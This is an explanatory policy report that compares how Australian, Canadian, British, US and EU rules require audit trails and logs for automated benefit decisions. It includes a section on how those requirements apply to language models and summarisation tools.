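The wording is so similar that Canada probably borrowed it from Australia, whose guide is twelve years older than the Canadian directive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision-Making* (2007), a summary of the original checklist, already had a part on "Audit issues". In his speech that year, McMillan called for an audit trail that covers every step and a system that identifies the decision-maker's delegated authority.

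Some wording could have come from Canada, since the 2025 Australian edition lists the Canadian directive among its resources. Either way, Canada now asks departments that use machine learning to answer questions that closely match a checklist from the era of hand-written rules.

### A benefits model that could not give reasons

The department behind the Canadian unemployment-benefit tool answered those questions for a statistical model. Staff have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about an old claim. About 300,000 of these tasks have arisen each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged.

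The department planned to close the tasks with no predicted change, so that officers could work on the others. Officers would check a random sample of the closed tasks and recalculate a benefit whenever the claimant asked about it. In the assessment, the worst case is a claimant who is owed more money but whose claim the model labels "no change".

The assessment also reports that the model accurately identifies unchanged claims "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the model's "no change" predictions are right, or that the model recognises 90% of the claims that need no change. Under the first meaning, closing 100,000 tasks would leave about 10,000 benefits wrong. Under the second, the number could be higher or lower, and the assessment doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

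The department reported that the audit trail would record every recommendation and the version that produced it. But it answered "no" when asked whether:

- the decision points linked to legislation, policy or procedures;
- the audit trail showed an authorised decision-maker;
- the trail could help generate a notice with reasons;
- the system could produce reasons when required.

The tool still received the lowest rating, Level I, with 30 risk points. At that level, the directive required no peer review and allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The worse answers on the audit trail did not raise the rating, because missing safeguards never add to the risk score, and better answers could not have lowered it any further.

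The department also said that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, so it received no risk points for opacity. That answer is hard to reconcile with the rest, because the system couldn't produce reasons. Departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, so an outsider who wants to rely on the score has to check the answers.

The Secretariat has changed the questionnaire since then. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that officials adjust the scoring as they add questions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

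### Britain, the United States and the courts

British guidance is closer to advice on good documentation than to a specification for an audit trail. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), data-protection law requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, keep a record of how they process personal data and assess high-risk uses in advance. The ICO also suggests recording which designs the organisation rejected and why, how error rates differ between groups, and who received an explanation. Each organisation can decide which of these extra records it needs, depending on the risk.

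The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Ana might learn from such a description that the city uses a model to read letters and what role officials play, but not what the model read in her letter. The requirement is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and it covers central government, so a city council would not have to comply.

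In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets binding requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive some requirements. The memorandum does not specify what agencies must record about each decision, so two agencies could both comply and keep very different evidence.

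UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* include auditability among their principles. The guidelines are voluntary, and a court that adopted them would still have to decide what to record.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU has turned logging into a legal duty for high-risk AI, a category that includes systems public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits. Three articles of the AI Act divide the work:

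- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26 gives the organisation using the system the same duty for the logs it controls.

Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be short for a benefit dispute. The city refused Ana on 9 March, so an agency that kept only the minimum could delete its logs of her case in September.

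Article 12 is also less specific than the Australian guide about what a log must contain. The logged events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. The article doesn't list the facts, the decision points or the legal source of each rule as things to log for a benefit decision. A log might show that a model ran on Ana's file and produced a score, but not which clause an official then applied.

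Like Article 86, Article 12 probably leaves out hand-written rules, so it would not have covered Robodebt's division by 26. Canada's directive covers both hand-written rules and learned models.

The Act's original text applied these duties to benefit systems from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest for this type of system. An agency should check for amendments before relying on the 2026 date.

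### The five questions compared

| Document | Record of each decision | Old decisions | Readable rules | Legal source | Must agencies comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide | Generated from the rules and facts | Run old rules for backdated cases | Yes, for people outside IT | Cite one for every rule | No |
| Digital Transformation Agency's standard | Logging, with contents left largely open | Similar performance on the same data | Explainable information for auditors | Check compliance with legislation | "Must", but many measures are optional |
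| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's assessment | Asks about outputs and decision points | Asks for the version, not for a rerun | Asks whether the process is hard to explain | Asks whether decision points have one | Assessment is mandatory; a "no" costs points |
| ICO's guidance | Suggests records of models and explanations | Track model versions | Plain-language explanations | Legal basis for using personal data | Only the underlying legal duties |
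| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Yes, for federal agencies, with waivers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Yes, for high-risk AI |

Only the Ombudsman's guide, which is not binding, recommends that an agency be able to run its old rules. An agency could comply with all the binding rules in the table and still be unable to repeat an old decision.

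### What agencies have disclosed

Before anyone can audit a system, they have to know that it exists. Australian agencies already have a duty under freedom-of-information law to publish operational information, such as the rules and practices they use in decisions. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, or OAIC, checked how well 23 agencies with legal permission to automate decisions were doing this. Its staff reviewed the agencies' websites in October 2025 and published the results in January 2026:

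| What the review found | Agencies |
|---|---|
| The agency disclosed that it automated decisions | 4 |
| Outside sources suggested that it did, but it had not disclosed this | 2 |
| The review could not establish whether it did | 17 |

Some of the 17 agencies may not automate any decisions, so we cannot conclude that 19 agencies broke the law. The disclosure rate among actual or likely users is 67% (four of six) if none of the 17 automates decisions, and 17% (four of 23) if all of them do. The regulator could not narrow this range from public sources, which is probably the more important finding. A claimant like Ana would have even less chance of finding out whether an agency automates its decisions.

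The review also measured only disclosure. An agency could disclose that it automates decisions without keeping usable records of them, or keep excellent records without disclosing the system. The OAIC plans to revise its guidelines to name automated decision-making expressly as operational information. This would clarify the existing duty without adding requirements for audit trails.

A more specific duty can come from the law that authorises the automation. In *Automated decision making*, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) advises Australian departments on what to include when they request new legislation. The Office considers it good practice for the legislation to require the agency to publish the arrangement and the decisions the system may make. A reader could then compare the published list with the powers in the statute, but would still need the coded rules to find a clause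 missing from the code.

Canada's system produces more public material, but reviews have found gaps in it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments did not have to release information about completed peer reviews and that the directive was unclear about when to publish assessments. Consultation slides from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) added that the quality checks did not cover tracing and retaining the data a system used and generated. The Secretariat has amended the directive since then, most recently in June 2025.

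These findings concern whether agencies publish and record what they should. There is much less evidence on whether doing so reduces unlawful decisions. The Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to possible reforms, reports that early research on openness is encouraging but more is needed to find out which approaches work best.

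### Proposed changes in Australia

The Robodebt scheme led to pressure for binding rules in Australia. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead a federal effort to regulate automated decision-making.

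Kate Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 is separate from the government's plan, and its limits on automating discretion would go further than the Ombudsman's guide. Chaney is an independent MP, so her bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. Neither the plan nor the bill places duties on agencies until Parliament passes legislation.

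The details of any new law will matter more than whether it uses the word "auditability". A server log that shows only when the program ran would satisfy a duty to "keep records". An auditor could find Ana's missing clause if the law instead required keeping the facts, the rules and their legal sources.

### Applying these requirements to language models

The 2025 Australian guide refers to newer AI policies, but its advice on coded rules repeats much of an earlier Commonwealth Ombudsman edition almost word for word. That advice works well for a program with three clauses but is harder to apply to a language model that reads Ana's file and proposes a refusal, because the model contains no list of coded rules for staff to compare with the statute.

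The nearest equivalent is the prompt, where the city could include all three clauses, each labeled with its section number. An auditor could then confirm that the city gave the model the right law, but not that the model applied it, because the model may not follow the prompt. In the rule program, each citation is attached to an instruction that the computer executes.

Canada's question about reasons can reward a department for text that may not reflect how its system reached a decision. The unemployment-benefit department answered "no" because its random forest could not produce reasons. A department using a language model could answer "yes" because the model can generate reasons for almost anything. It would be more useful to ask whether the reasons come from the process that produced the decision.

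Two other Canadian questions are whether the system bases its decision on everything the client provided and whether it considers only relevant information. For hand-written rules, a programmer can answer both by reading the code. For a language model, the log can show that Ana's letter was in the prompt, but not which sentences affected the result. The department could test this by changing one fact at a time, which would give it evidence about the cases it tries but no guarantee about others.

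The revised questionnaire also asks whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic, and describes deterministic models as ones that "follow precise rules and generate single outcome". This description combines two properties, following rules and producing a single outcome. A language model running on batch-invariant software can give the same answer every time without following any legal rule that a person could read. A department that ticked "deterministic" for such a model would be right that its output is repeatable, but a reader might conclude that somebody had coded the law.

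The Australian guide recommends testing after every modification, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated assessment when an existing system changes significantly. An agency can do neither unless it knows about the change. If a vendor replaces a model without changing its name, the agency may find out only after the new model has handled real claims. Running the same set of test claims every day would reveal some of these changes, but not one that affects only unusual cases.

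A rule program that passes a test with a known outcome will pass it again until somebody changes the program or its software. A model that gives the right answer in 90% of runs will usually pass a single test, but if the runs are independent, its chance of passing 20 times in a row is only about 12% (0.9^20). An agency that follows the guide's advice on known outcomes should therefore run each case many times when it tests a model, and decide beforehand how many failures it will tolerate.

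Tools that only support an official can raise the same difficulties, and Canadian departments have begun to publish assessments of them. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rated a prototype AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II during the design phase. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that summarises medical and service records for disability claims, where employees review the information and make every final decision.

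The veterans' tool links its summaries to the original documents, so an employee can quickly check a doubtful statement. This adapts the older advice about citing sources to a system that handles facts rather than rules. But the links don't help when the summary omits something, such as a medical report that supports the claim, because the employee has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. To measure how often this happens, the department would have to give some complete files to people who haven't seen the summaries and compare their findings with what the tool included.
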